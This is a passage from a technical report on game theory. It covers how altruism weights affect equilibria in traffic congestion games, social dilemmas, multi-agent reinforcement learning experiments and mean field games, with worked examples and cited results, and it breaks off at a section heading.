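With three or more players, Berge's condition is stricter than equilibrium at ξ = 1, because it also rules out outcomes that several people could improve by acting together. Suppose someone needs two others to help move a piano. If neither helps, neither can improve matters by helping alone, so this is an equilibrium even among people who care only about others. It is not a Berge equilibrium, because the two could improve matters by both helping.

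## What happens when players have different weights?

Suppose that half of the cars on a road network belong to a fleet programmed to minimise everyone's total travel time, while the human drivers in the other cars are selfish. The total travel time can be higher than with either a fully selfish population or a fully altruistic one, rather than falling between the two.

An altruist judges a change of route assuming that nobody else will move. But when she leaves a crowded road, selfish drivers may take the space and cancel the saving she expected.

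### A network that altruists make slower

The following example adapts one from *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019). Two units of traffic cross the Wheatstone network, which has junctions u and v between the origin and the destination. The road from the origin to u and the road from v to the destination each cost t when they carry t units of traffic. The road from the origin to v and the road from u to the destination always cost 1 each, and the one-way road from u to v costs nothing. A direct road also connects the origin to the destination and always costs 2.9.

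If all drivers are selfish, half go through u and half through v. Each has a cost of 2, so the total is 4.

If a few of the drivers who go through u become full altruists, they move to the direct road. Their old route has a marginal social cost of 3, because each unit of traffic on it bears a cost of 2 and adds 1 to the cost of others, while the direct road costs only 2.9. Their move makes space on the road to u. Selfish drivers who used to go straight to v now go to u first and cross over, until the road to u is as full as before. Nobody has gained, because the selfish drivers still have a cost of 2 and the altruists' cost has risen from 2 to 2.9.

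| Share of altruists | Traffic crossing from u to v | Traffic on the direct road | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.45 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.445 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.175 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | 3.995 |

The loads in each row are the only equilibrium loads. The mixed population does worse than the selfish one until altruists make up more than 99.7 per cent of the traffic. If every driver instead had a weight of 0.5, the average in the third row, the total would be 4.

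In Brown and Marden's version, the direct road costs 3, the altruists are drivers who respond to tolls, and the total cost rises from 4 to 5. They prove that any rule that sets each road's toll without regard to the rest of the network must raise the total cost on some networks if it lowers it on others.

### What is left of the comparison argument

When all players had the same weight, we compared two equilibria by writing one inequality for each and cancelling the selfish potential P, which left only the total cost. Players with different weights generally have no common potential, and even when they do, the same steps don't leave only the total cost.

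Suppose every road has a cost of the form a·t^d + b, with the same power d. As we saw earlier, a driver of weight α then acts as if the fixed part b were divided by 1 + dα, and the equilibrium minimises one convex function. That function includes each group's free-flow time, the total time its journeys would take on empty roads, multiplied by 1/(1 + dα). If we raise one group's weight and leave the others alone, the equilibria before and after each minimise their own version of the function. Adding the two resulting inequalities cancels everything except that group's free-flow time and shows that it cannot fall. This does not determine whether the total cost rises or falls. In the example, the altruists move from a route with a free-flow time of 1 to one with a free-flow time of 2.9.

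Altruists therefore make no difference when all routes have the same free-flow time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves this directly. A full altruist multiplies the traffic-dependent part of every route's cost by d + 1, so she ranks the routes in the same order as a selfish driver.

### Parallel roads and central routing

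The price of anarchy is much better when every road runs directly from the origin to the destination and is open to everyone. Chen and Kempe showed that if each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, it is then at most 1/ᾱ, where ᾱ is the average weight, however the weights are distributed. The only other requirement is that marginal social costs never fall as load rises.

For convex costs, Chen and colleagues give a sharper bound. Take the worst-case ratio for a population in which everyone has weight α, and average its inverse over the actual distribution of weights. The price of anarchy is at most the inverse of that average. With linear costs the ratio is 4/3 for selfish drivers and 1 for full altruists, so if a share λ of the drivers are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the bound is

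1/[(3/4)(1 − λ) + λ] = 4/(3 + λ).

At λ = 0.5 the bound is 1.143, compared with 1.067 when everyone has weight 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any given average weight, the bound is highest for a mixture of full altruists and selfish players and lowest for equal weights.

This ranking applies only to the bounds, though, and a particular network may behave differently. On Pigou's two roads, a population that is half altruistic and half selfish reaches the optimal total cost of 0.75, because the altruists all take the slow road. If everyone has weight 0.5 instead, the total cost is higher, at 0.778.

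Full altruists among selfish drivers behave like traffic that a benevolent authority controls. The bound of 1/λ therefore also holds when an authority routes a share λ of the traffic and announces its routes before the selfish drivers choose theirs. Roughgarden had already proved this in 2004 and given an explicit method for finding the authority's routes.

Announcing the routes first can help. In the network with the direct road, an authority that controls half of the traffic could split its cars evenly between u and v and keep them there. The selfish drivers would then split evenly too, and the total would be 4 instead of 4.9. Central control alone doesn't achieve this. Yi and Wei show that when costs are convex and the authority chooses at the same time as the human drivers, the equilibria are the same as with independent altruistic cars.

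For atomic players who each pick one resource from a common list, Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound. If costs are linear and a share λ of the players are full altruists while the rest are selfish, the ratio for pure equilibria is at most

(4 − 2λ)/(3 − λ),

which falls from 4/3 to 1 as λ rises. The proof separates the resources that at least one altruist uses from all the others. Some optimum puts at least as many players on each of the altruists' resources as the equilibrium does, so there is no overcrowding there. On the other resources the players are all selfish, and the bound of 4/3 for selfish play applies to them. What remains is to show that these resources account for only a limited part of the total cost.

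Much less is known about atomic games with linear costs in which players choose sets of resources. The ratio is 2.5 if all players are selfish and 3 if all are full altruists. For a mixture of the two, Chen and colleagues give a bound of 7, though it also covers players who randomise. Bilò lowers the bound to 4 for pure equilibria but finds no example that attains it.

### Roads that are closed to some drivers

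Even on parallel roads, altruists can do harm if they cannot use every road. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives an example with three roads and one unit of traffic. Road 1 always costs 2, road 2 costs 2t, and road 3 always costs 1. Half of the drivers cannot use road 3.

If everyone is selfish, these drivers take road 2, the others take road 3, and everyone has a cost of 1. If the restricted drivers are instead full altruists, they are willing to move to road 1, because its marginal social cost is 2, the same as that of road 2 when it carries half of the traffic. If road 1 had a slightly lower cost, they would strictly prefer it. The unrestricted drivers then move to road 2, where they still have a cost of 1, and the total cost rises from 1 to 1.5.

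Brown proves that nothing worse can happen on any series-parallel network with linear costs. For polynomial costs of degree d, altruists can raise the total to at most 1 + d·m times the selfish total, where m is the share of altruists or of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller. The worst case is always an even split, where altruists can raise the total to 50% above the selfish total if costs are linear. The selfish total itself is at most a third above the optimum in that setting.

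### Series-parallel networks that are open to everyone

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give conditions that rule out such harm. Their theorem states that the total cost never rises when selfish drivers become altruists if the network is series-parallel, both types of driver may use every route, and the costs are polynomials with non-negative coefficients.

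They also show that the total can rise when either form of access is missing. If nobody may use one of the possible routes, a series-parallel network can behave like the network with junctions u and v, and the total can rise from 4 to 5. If only the altruists are barred from a road, three parallel roads are enough to raise the total from 2 to 2 + d, where d is the degree of the cost functions.

But the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose 20 units of traffic can take a direct road or go through a halfway point, with a choice of two roads on each leg. Everyone can use all five routes.

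| Road | Cost | Load if all are selfish | Load if half are altruists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First leg, road A | t | 5 | 5.125 |
| First leg, road B | 4 + t | 1 | 1.125 |
| Second leg, road C | t | 6 | 5.75 |
| Second leg, road D | 11.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direct road | 4 + t/2 | 14 | 13.75 |
| Total cost | | 220 | 220.375 |

When half of the drivers are altruistic, every route that selfish drivers use costs 10.875, and all other routes cost more. The altruists use B followed by C, B followed by D, and the direct road, which all have the lowest available marginal social cost, 17.75. So this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is higher than the selfish equilibrium's. If all drivers were altruistic, the total cost would be 217.5.

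The altruists choose road B because its marginal social cost is 6.25, compared with 10.25 on road A. But selfish drivers keep the travel times on A and B equal, so when altruists join B, some selfish drivers move to A, where they do more harm. Hill and Brown's proof relies on a lemma that a route with selfish drivers on it never loses traffic when altruists turn selfish. But here, traffic on the route along A and C would fall from 5.125 to 5.

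The increase is less than 0.2 per cent, so the theorem may still be a fair guide in practice. Hill and Brown cite an earlier, narrower guarantee by Sekar and colleagues for linear costs on extension-parallel networks joined end to end. Yi and Wei prove that altruists never raise the total on sets of parallel roads joined end to end if all costs have the form a·t^d + b with the same d.

Chen and colleagues point out that on general networks the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large for any share of altruists below 100 per cent, even when all drivers have the same origin and destination. This follows from a result of Bonifaci and co-authors.

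### Predicting the effect on a given network

Yi and Wei also give a test for whether the first few altruists will raise the total cost on a particular network. It applies when costs are linear, selfish drivers leave the route with the lowest marginal social cost unused, and some technical conditions hold. The test compares the time the altruists give up with the time everyone saves as a result.

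In the last example, the first altruists take B and then D, which takes 16.5 instead of 11, so each unit of altruistic traffic sacrifices 5.5. It also lowers the travel time of all 20 units by 0.25, a saving of 5. Total travel time therefore rises at first by 0.5 per unit of altruists. In the network with junctions u and v, the sacrifice was 0.9 and the saving was zero.

In one of Yi and Wei's computed examples, the total cost rises until about 5 per cent of the traffic is altruistic and then starts to fall. In another, on the same network with a different cost for the direct road, it falls overall as the altruistic share grows. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) reports simulations of automated vehicles at a motorway bottleneck in which partly altruistic vehicles lower the total cost, but by less than fully altruistic ones.

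### Cooperation among strangers

The same problem occurs outside traffic. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study large populations in which everyone either cooperates or defects. They prove that full altruists can lower the average payoff only if the average payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate and there are enough altruists.

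In their example, two cooperators receive 21 each and two defectors receive 20 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives 1 and the defector 22. When a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

20 − 17u + 18u².

Selfish people always defect, which gives an average of 20. The average falls to a minimum of about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate, then rises to 21 when everybody does. If at least 47 per cent of the population are altruists, the minimum is an equilibrium, because the slope there is zero and no altruist can improve the average by switching. Hill and colleagues therefore report a loss of 20 per cent.

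That equilibrium is a tipping point, but the mixed population also has a bad equilibrium that is stable. If 60 per cent are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average is 16.3, and any altruist who defected would lower it further. Cooperation by all the altruists is better than universal defection only when they make up more than 94 per cent of the population.

### One altruistic company

In these examples the altruists bear the loss. A large player may instead gain from her own altruism, because others respond to it. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) studies two companies that each send one unit of traffic to the same destination. Each has its own link and can also send traffic to the other's link, at an extra cost of 1 per unit. A link has zero cost up to a load of 0.999. Beyond that its cost rises steeply, reaching 0.1 at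 a load of 1.

Both companies would be best off using only their own links, at a cost of 0.1 each. But if one company sends a thousandth of its traffic across, its own link becomes free and the other's cost doubles. The other company has the same incentive. At the selfish equilibrium, each sends 49.5 per cent of its traffic across, the load on each link is still 1, and each company's cost is 0.595.

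If one company gives the other's cost full weight, there is an equilibrium in which this altruist sends nothing across and the selfish company sends only a thousandth of its traffic. The altruist's cost falls from 0.595 to 0.2, and the selfish company's falls to 0.0012. The selfish company gains more, and the total cost is almost optimal. With steeper links and a higher cost of crossing, the altruist's gain can be arbitrarily large.

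The selfish company must believe that the altruist will not retaliate. Once the selfish company has settled on its routes, the altruist could reduce its own cost from 0.2 to 0.0024 by sending 0.2 per cent of its traffic across, so Azad and Musacchio stress that the altruist must commit credibly. The altruist also needs some luck, because at α = 1 there are many other equilibria, including some in which both companies send almost half of their traffic across and do hardly better than under selfish play.

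### A separate weight for each pair

People usually care more about their friends than about strangers. To model this, de Keijzer and colleagues let player i minimise the sum of γ_ij·C_j over all players j, where γ_ij is the weight she gives to player j's cost. Her weight on her own cost is 1. If every other weight equals α, this is the model we have used so far.

Bilò studies these games for linear congestion costs and weights between 0 and 1. If every two players give each other's costs the same weight (γ_ij = γ_ji), the game has a potential and therefore a pure equilibrium. When two players share a resource that costs a·t for t users, each adds a to the other's cost. Since their weights are equal, a single term in the potential can represent both players' concern. If the weights are not symmetric, there may be no pure equilibrium, even with three players.

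Whom players care about can matter more than how much they care. Suppose four players sit around a square table, and each gives full weight to her two neighbours and none to the player opposite. Each owns a resource with cost t, and she can use either her own resource or both of her neighbours' resources.

If all four use their own resources, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If all four use their neighbours' resources, each resource has two users, so each player has a cost of 4 and the total is 16. Suppose one player now goes back to her own resource:

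- Her own cost falls from 4 to 3.
- Her two neighbours, who are using her resource, each pay 1 more.
- The player opposite, who shared both of the resources she left, pays 2 less.

Going back would therefore help her and lower the total. But she counts the harm to her neighbours and ignores the benefit to the player opposite, so she stays, and the total remains four times the optimum. If she weighted the other three players equally, at any value from 0 to 1, the harm and the benefit would cancel and she would go back.

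Bilò proves that over all linear congestion games with such weights, the price of anarchy is exactly 17/3, or about 5.67, nearly twice the figure for full altruists. In the worst case, the players on the resources she would join are all friends and those on the resources she would leave are all strangers. If a resource with cost t has x users at the equilibrium and y at the optimum, the equilibrium conditions then imply that the sum of x² over the resources is at most the sum of y(2x + 1). For whole numbers,

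y(2x + 1) ≤ (17/5)y² + (2/5)x²,

so the smoothness method gives a ratio of (17/5)/(1 − 2/5) = 17/3. Games in which each player picks a single resource, and any two players are either full friends or strangers, come arbitrarily close to it.

Friendship can also leave the best equilibrium further from the optimum than it ever is among selfish players. Bilò shows that when players' regard for each other is mutual but unequal, the price of stability is between 1.707 and 2, compared with 1.577 for selfish players.

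## How much weight makes the social optimum an equilibrium?

The price of anarchy measures how bad the outcome can be at a given weight. We can also take a single game and ask how large the weight must be for a social optimum to be an equilibrium.

Apt and Schäfer (2014), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add *a* times the total welfare to each player's payoff, where total welfare is the sum of all payoffs. The *selfishness level* of the game is the smallest *a* ≥ 0 at which some social optimum is a pure equilibrium. It is infinite if no *a* is large enough. On the scale of α, this is a weight of

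α = a/(1 + a)

on the total. A selfishness level of 1 therefore corresponds to α = 0.5, and a level of 3 to α = 0.75. Every optimum is an equilibrium at α = 1, so an infinite level means that no weight below 1 is enough. Because the test for an equilibrium is linear in α, an optimum that is an equilibrium at one weight stays one at every higher weight up to 1. We can therefore call the smallest sufficient α the game's threshold.

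### Gain and harm

Suppose the players are at an optimum, and one of them could lower her own cost by g if she switched. Her switch would raise the others' costs by h in total, and h is at least g because the total cost cannot fall below the optimum. She stays if g is at most αh, that is, if

α ≥ g/h.

The threshold for an optimum is the largest value of g/h over all moves that would lower the moving player's own cost. If a game has several optima, the game's threshold is the lowest of their thresholds. Apt and Schäfer divide g by the rise in total cost, h − g, and call the result the move's appeal factor. Converting the appeal factor from their scale to α gives g/h again.

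We can apply the formula to the ten drivers from earlier, who choose between a road with cost t and a road with cost 10.5. At the optimum, five drivers use each road. A driver who switches from the second road to the first lowers her own cost by 4.5, from 10.5 to 6, and adds 1 to the cost of each of the five drivers already there. The threshold is 4.5/5 = 0.9, the weight at which the optimum first appeared in the earlier table.

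In a finite game, the threshold is below 1 unless every optimum has a move with g = h, which leads to another optimum where the player's own cost is lower. In matching pennies, for example, every profile is optimal and the loser can always win by switching, so the selfishness level is infinite. A finite game with a potential always has an optimum without such a move, namely one with the lowest potential among the optima. No player can lower her own cost by moving from it to another optimum, because that would lower the potential further.

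Every finite congestion game therefore has a threshold below 1, but no single weight below 1 works for all of them. Bilò's exact price of stability for atomic games with linear costs exceeds 1 for every α below 1, so at each such weight some games have no socially optimal equilibrium.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how much the players lose by being selfish. Suppose two players receive 1 each if they cooperate. A lone defector receives 1 + x, with x between 0 and 1, and leaves the other with nothing. The defector gains x and the other player loses 1, so the threshold is x, whatever they receive if both defect. With x = 0.1 and a payoff of 0.01 each for mutual defection, selfish players lose 99 per cent of the possible welfare, but a weight of 0.1 is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. With x = 0.9 and a payoff of 0.99 each, they lose only 1 per cent, but the threshold is 0.9.

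### Two dilemmas with many players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, each player can pay a cost c to give every other player a benefit b, where b is greater than c. The optimum is for everyone to pay. A player who stops paying saves c and takes b from each of the n − 1 others, so the threshold is

α = c/(b(n − 1)).

On Apt and Schäfer's scale this is c/(b(n − 1) − c).

In the public goods game, each player decides how much of her budget to put into a common fund. An organiser multiplies the fund by c, which lies between 1 and n, and divides it equally among all the players. If a player contributes one unit less, she keeps that unit and loses c/n of it from her share of the fund, while each of the others also loses c/n. The threshold is

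α = (1 − c/n)/((n − 1)c/n) = (n − c)/(c(n − 1)),

which corresponds to a selfishness level of (1 − c/n)/(c − 1).

The table gives both thresholds, with b = 2 and c = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and c = 2 in the public goods game.

| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma: α | Selfishness level | Public goods: α | Selfishness level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
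| 5 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.45 | 0.818 |
| very many | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Selfish players contribute nothing in either game, except in the two-player public goods game, where they are indifferent. A larger group makes cooperation easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each extra player also benefits from the same sacrifice. It makes cooperation harder in the public goods game, because a contribution of one unit is worth c in total however many people share it, and the contributor's own share shrinks as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed both effects that the second formula predicts, with more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

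In both games, a player's gain and the harm she does are the same whatever the others choose. Above the threshold, cooperation is therefore always her best choice, and the optimum is the only equilibrium. In most games, the gain and the harm vary with the others' choices, so this argument does not apply.

### Large gains at little cost to the group

The threshold is close to 1 when a player can save a lot by deviating from the optimum while barely raising the total cost. Suppose Ann has to use a facility that costs 10. Bob can share it with her, so that each pays 5, or pay 2 for his own. Sharing is optimal. If Bob leaves, he saves 3 and Ann pays 5 more, so the threshold is 0.6. Apt and Schäfer show that when each player uses one facility and its users split the cost equally, the threshold is at most 1 minus twice the ratio of the lowest facility cost to the highest, or zero if that is negative.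 This bound doesn't depend on the number of players.

Now suppose that if Bob shares with Ann, he also needs a second facility, which costs 2, and that his alternative to both facilities costs 2.01. If he leaves, he saves 4.99 and Ann again pays 5 more, so the total rises by only 0.01. The threshold is 0.998.

When strategies are continuous, a player can often make the rise in total cost as small as she likes in proportion to her gain. Take Cournot competition between the two firms from earlier, which produce for free and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Their joint profit, Q(1 − Q), is highest at Q = 1/2, however they divide the output. Suppose they divide it equally and one firm produces ε more. Its profit rises by ε(1/4 − ε), while the joint profit falls by only ε². The other firm loses ε/4, so the firm resists the temptation only if

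α ≥ 1 − 4ε.

A weight of 0.6 is enough to rule out an output increase of 0.1, but ruling out an increase of 0.01 takes a weight of 0.96, and no weight below 1 rules out every increase. Dividing the output unequally doesn't help, because the firm with the smaller output then gains even more by producing more, so the selfishness level is infinite.

At a smooth optimum inside the strategy set, a small change by one player has no first-order effect on the total cost. If the change gives her a first-order reduction in her own cost, she will therefore make it at any α below 1. Such an optimum can be an equilibrium below α = 1 only if every player's own marginal cost is also zero there. The public goods game also has continuous strategies, but its threshold is below 1 because its optimum is at the edge of the strategy set, where each unit withheld lowers welfare by c − 1.

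The tragedy of the commons, in which players choose how much of a shared resource to take, has the same payoffs as this Cournot game, except that everyone receives nothing if the players together try to take more than the whole resource. Its selfishness level is infinite for the same reason.

But altruism can bring a large benefit even when the level is infinite. By the earlier profit formula, the two firms earn 98 per cent of the highest joint profit at α = 0.5. The infinite level only means that they never reach 100 per cent. If the firms could only choose multiples of 0.05, the optimum would become an equilibrium at α = 0.8.

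Bertrand competition also has an infinite level, and there altruism really does achieve nothing below α = 1. Two firms with the same production cost set prices, and the cheaper one serves all the customers. If they set the same price, they split the profit. Total welfare here counts only the firms' profits, so the best outcome is for both to charge the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts this price gains almost all of the other's half of the profit, so g/h can be as close to 1 as we like. Firms have the same incentive to undercut at every other price above cost. At any non-negative weight below 1, even 0.99, the only pure equilibrium is therefore for both firms to charge no more than their cost and earn nothing, just as selfish firms would.

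### Worse equilibria may remain

The selfishness level requires only that one optimum be an equilibrium. It is zero in the earlier game where two players choose left or right, because both choosing left is optimal and is an equilibrium for selfish players. But both choosing right, which has twice the cost, is also an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1.

The Traveler's Dilemma has a much larger gap. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, each player receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, except that the player who named it gets a bonus b > 1 and the other pays a penalty of b. The optimum is for both to name 100. A player who names 99 instead receives 99 + b, a gain of b − 1, and the other's payoff falls from 100 to 99 − b, a loss of b + 1. Larger cuts are less tempting, so the threshold is

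α = (b − 1)/(b + 1),

which corresponds to a selfishness level of (b − 1)/2. It is 1/3 for a bonus of 2 and 0.82 for a bonus of 10.

Selfish players have only one equilibrium, in which both name 2. This remains an equilibrium at every weight up to 1, because a player who names a higher number loses b and gives the other exactly b. The calculation for undercutting is the same at any shared number above 2 as at 100, so when the weight reaches the threshold, all 99 pairs of equal numbers are equilibria, with total payoffs ranging from 4 to 200. The threshold does not determine which of them the players will reach.

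Apt and Schäfer considered asking instead for the smallest weight at which every equilibrium is optimal, but found the idea unpromising because the answer is so often infinite. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use a different requirement, that the optimum consist of dominant strategies. Their players need not be altruists. They sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of her payoff and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 players. Dividing the resulting payoff by s shows that each player then behaves as if she had the weight

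α = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

In the earlier game where two players are careful or careless, both being careful is an equilibrium from α = 1/3, so the players could keep 75 per cent of their own payoffs. But being careful is worse than being careless against a careless player at any weight below 1, so being careful is a dominant strategy only if they share everything equally. Willis and colleagues also let each player give different shares to different people, which in some games lets players keep much more of their own payoffs.

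### How many altruists are enough?

An authority may find it easier to persuade some people to be fully altruistic than to make everyone equally and moderately altruistic. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik look for the smallest number of full altruists needed to make a social optimum an equilibrium when everyone else is selfish.

In the example with ten drivers and two roads, five drivers must be altruists for the social optimum to be an equilibrium. The drivers on the fast road would stay there even if they were selfish, but each driver on the slow road would switch unless she were an altruist. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium if all ten drivers have a weight of 0.9, or if the five on the slow road have a weight of 1 and the other five have a weight of 0.

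When each player chooses a single resource but players have different lists to choose from, it also matters who the altruists are. Suppose we know how many players the optimum assigns to each resource. An altruist will stay wherever we put her, since no single move can improve on the optimum. A selfish player will stay only if no other resource on her list would have a lower cost after she joined it. Finding the fewest altruists required is then a minimum-cost matching problem, in which assigning a player to a place costs 0 if she would stay there when selfish and 1 if she would have to be an altruist. Standard algorithms solve it quickly, and the minimum total cost is the number of altruists required.

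The same method works if each charge is the amount of money a player would want for accepting a given place. Hoefer and Skopalik show that the authority can then choose its payments so that no player gains by exaggerating that amount.

This only guarantees that one equilibrium is optimal. Sometimes no number of altruists makes every equilibrium optimal. Suppose three players choose between two resources. The first costs each user 16 if it has one user, 32 if it has two and 36 if it has three. The second always costs each user 45. If all three players use the first, the total cost is 108. The total would fall to 106 if two of them moved to the second, but rise to 109 if only one moved, so three full altruists can stay at 108.

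Even deciding whether any altruists are needed is NP-hard in road networks with only three drivers and linear costs. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The network has a series of stretches, one for each number k in the list, and a direct road that bypasses them all. Each stretch has two parallel roads, which cost 2kt and kt when t drivers use them. At the optimum, one driver takes the direct road and the other two go through the stretches without ever sharing a road.

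If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the direct road costs 4.5t. The two drivers in the stretches have a combined cost of 18, and either would move to the direct road if her own cost were above 9. Each has a cost of exactly 9 if one takes the expensive road in the stretches for 1 and 2 and the other takes it in the stretch for 3. If the numbers were 1, 1 and 4, no equal split would exist, so one driver would have a cost of at least 10 and the optimum would be an equilibrium only with an altruist. The problem is easier when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Hoefer and Skopalik cite a result by Kaporis and Spirakis that the smallest sufficient share of altruists can then be computed for any network with one origin and one destination.

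### Games played over changing states

In a *Markov game*, players act repeatedly, and their actions affect both their immediate rewards and the state they act in next. Fishing is an example, since today's catch affects tomorrow's stock. A strategy is a rule for acting in every state, and a player's payoff is her expected reward over time, with later rewards usually discounted. The definition of the threshold still applies, but there are far too many strategies to check every move away from the optimum. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) describe *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* as a first step towards extending the selfishness level to these games.

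*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates a threshold by training computer agents. The agents first learn to play selfishly, then keep learning while the researchers gradually increase the share of its reward that each agent gives away. The estimate is the smallest share at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the best that the researchers observed.

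Two of their games have seven agents who collect apples. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch, and never if the patch is empty. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which brings them no reward. After conversion to α, the average total rewards over five training runs were:

| Weight α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
| --- | --- | --- |
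| 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4289 |
| 0.75 | – | 4313 |

The estimated threshold is between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help, because even a selfish agent did best by eating the kind that benefited everyone.

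This procedure is a stricter test than the selfishness level, since the agents have to leave a selfish equilibrium, not merely stay at a good one. When the agents instead started from what they had learned alone, they also cooperated at a slightly lower weight, but took longer. But the best observed total may be well below the optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents never collected as much as one agent with all the patches to itself.

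In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) define the altruism level as the smallest α at which an optimum is an equilibrium, with α on the same scale as in this report. They then change the objective so that each player maximises the logarithm of her own payoff plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs. At α = 1, all players want to maximise the product of their payoffs, which is low if anyone receives very little. In a Markov game, each player's expected discounted reward takes the place of her payoff.

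Consider a two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays R each, a lone defector receives T > R, and the player she exploits receives S. With ordinary payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). With logarithms it is

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S),

which is always lower, because logarithms shrink gains relative to losses. For T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Unlike the selfishness level, though, it changes if every player receives the same fixed sum in addition. With 10 more for everyone, it is 0.44.

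Xu and colleagues tested this objective on seven agents in Clean Up. At α = 1, agents with the fair objective collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training and shared them fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the plain total collected about 40, and two agents picked nearly all of them while the others cleaned or did nothing.

The second group was trained to maximise the total and still ended up with a third as much, so its low score reflects a failure to learn. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent credited with everyone's apples can hardly tell which of its own actions helped. Short training may also have contributed, since their agents had only 300,000 steps in all. Willis and colleagues' agents had 18 million steps at each stage and learned to cooperate in Clean Up when they maximised the plain total.

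Full altruism was not the best weight with the fair objective either. Agents collected the most at α = 0.7 and the least at α = 1. With a second, less stable learning algorithm, they did best at α = 0.5. Xu and colleagues have no proof that either algorithm converges to an equilibrium, and they did not estimate the threshold for Clean Up itself. They also note that apples grew back too quickly in their version for seven agents to make them scarce.

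## How does the interpolation work in dynamic games with very large populations?

When thousands of boats fish the same waters, each owner adjusts her effort from week to week. A single boat hardly affects the stock, but the whole fleet can wipe it out. Mathematicians model such situations as *mean field games*, which Lasry and Lions and, independently, Huang, Malhamé and Caines introduced in 2006. Each player in a continuum controls a state that changes over time, such as her fishing effort. Her cost depends on her own state and on the distribution of states across the population.

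Each driver in the earlier traffic games also had a negligible effect on the whole, but chose only once. Here players act over time, face random shocks, and have to anticipate how the population will develop.

### Selfish play and control

Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, carry the interpolation between selfish play and the optimum over to these games. A player's state X changes according to

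dX_t = u_t dt + σ dW_t,

where u_t is the speed she chooses and W_t is random noise, independent for each player. If m_t is the distribution of states in the population at time t, her expected cost up to the final time T is

J(u; m) = E[∫ (½u_t² + f(X_t, m_t)) dt + g(X_T, m_T)].

In a selfish equilibrium, everyone follows a rule u that minimises J(u; m), where each player treats m as fixed when choosing a rule, and m is the distribution that results when everyone follows u. *Mean field control* instead looks for the rule that minimises the average cost C(u) when everyone follows it, taking into account that changing the rule also changes m.

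To compare the two solutions, let Y_t be the amount by which a slightly higher state at time t would raise a player's expected remaining cost. Since moving at speed u costs ½u², her best speed is −Y_t. For a selfish player,

Y_t = E_t[∫ ∂f/∂x ds + ∂g/∂x],

where the integral runs from t to T and E_t is the expectation given what has happened up to time t. Under mean field control the formula has an extra term:

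Y_t = E_t[∫ (∂f/∂x + H_f) ds + ∂g/∂x + H_g].

H_f and H_g measure the harm a player does to others. H_f(x, m) is the marginal effect on everyone else's cost f, through the distribution, when a player in state x raises her state. H_g is the corresponding effect on the final cost g.

### The equilibrium at weight α

Carmona and colleagues write λ for the altruism weight, which is α in our notation. Their player minimises

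(1 − α)·J(u; m) + α·C(u),

taking m as given, and in equilibrium m is again the distribution that her rule produces. At α = 0 this is the selfish equilibrium and at α = 1 it is the control problem. In between, the formula for Y_t contains αH_f and αH_g, so she counts the harm she does to others at the rate α, as an altruistic driver does on a road.

Taken literally, though, the term αC(u) describes a player who imagines the whole population adopting her rule. Carmona and colleagues interpret the term through a game with finitely many players. The game has N groups of N players, and each group chooses one rule for all its members. A share 1 − α of each player's interaction is with the whole population, which one group can barely influence, and a share α is within her own group. They conjecture that the equilibrium with a continuum of players is nearly an equilibrium of this game when N is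 large.

Every equilibrium at α = 1 is optimal because a group can change all its members' behaviour together, whereas two separate altruists can get stuck at a suboptimal equilibrium. Charging selfish players α times the harm they do, like a road toll, gives the same formula for Y_t. But when the average cost is not convex, players who pay the full charge may settle on a rule that satisfies the formula without minimising the average cost.

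The interpolation also describes a planner who changes the players' costs by raising α in small steps, letting the players find the new equilibrium before each new step. This works smoothly only if the equilibrium doesn't jump as α rises.

### Two kinds of monotonicity

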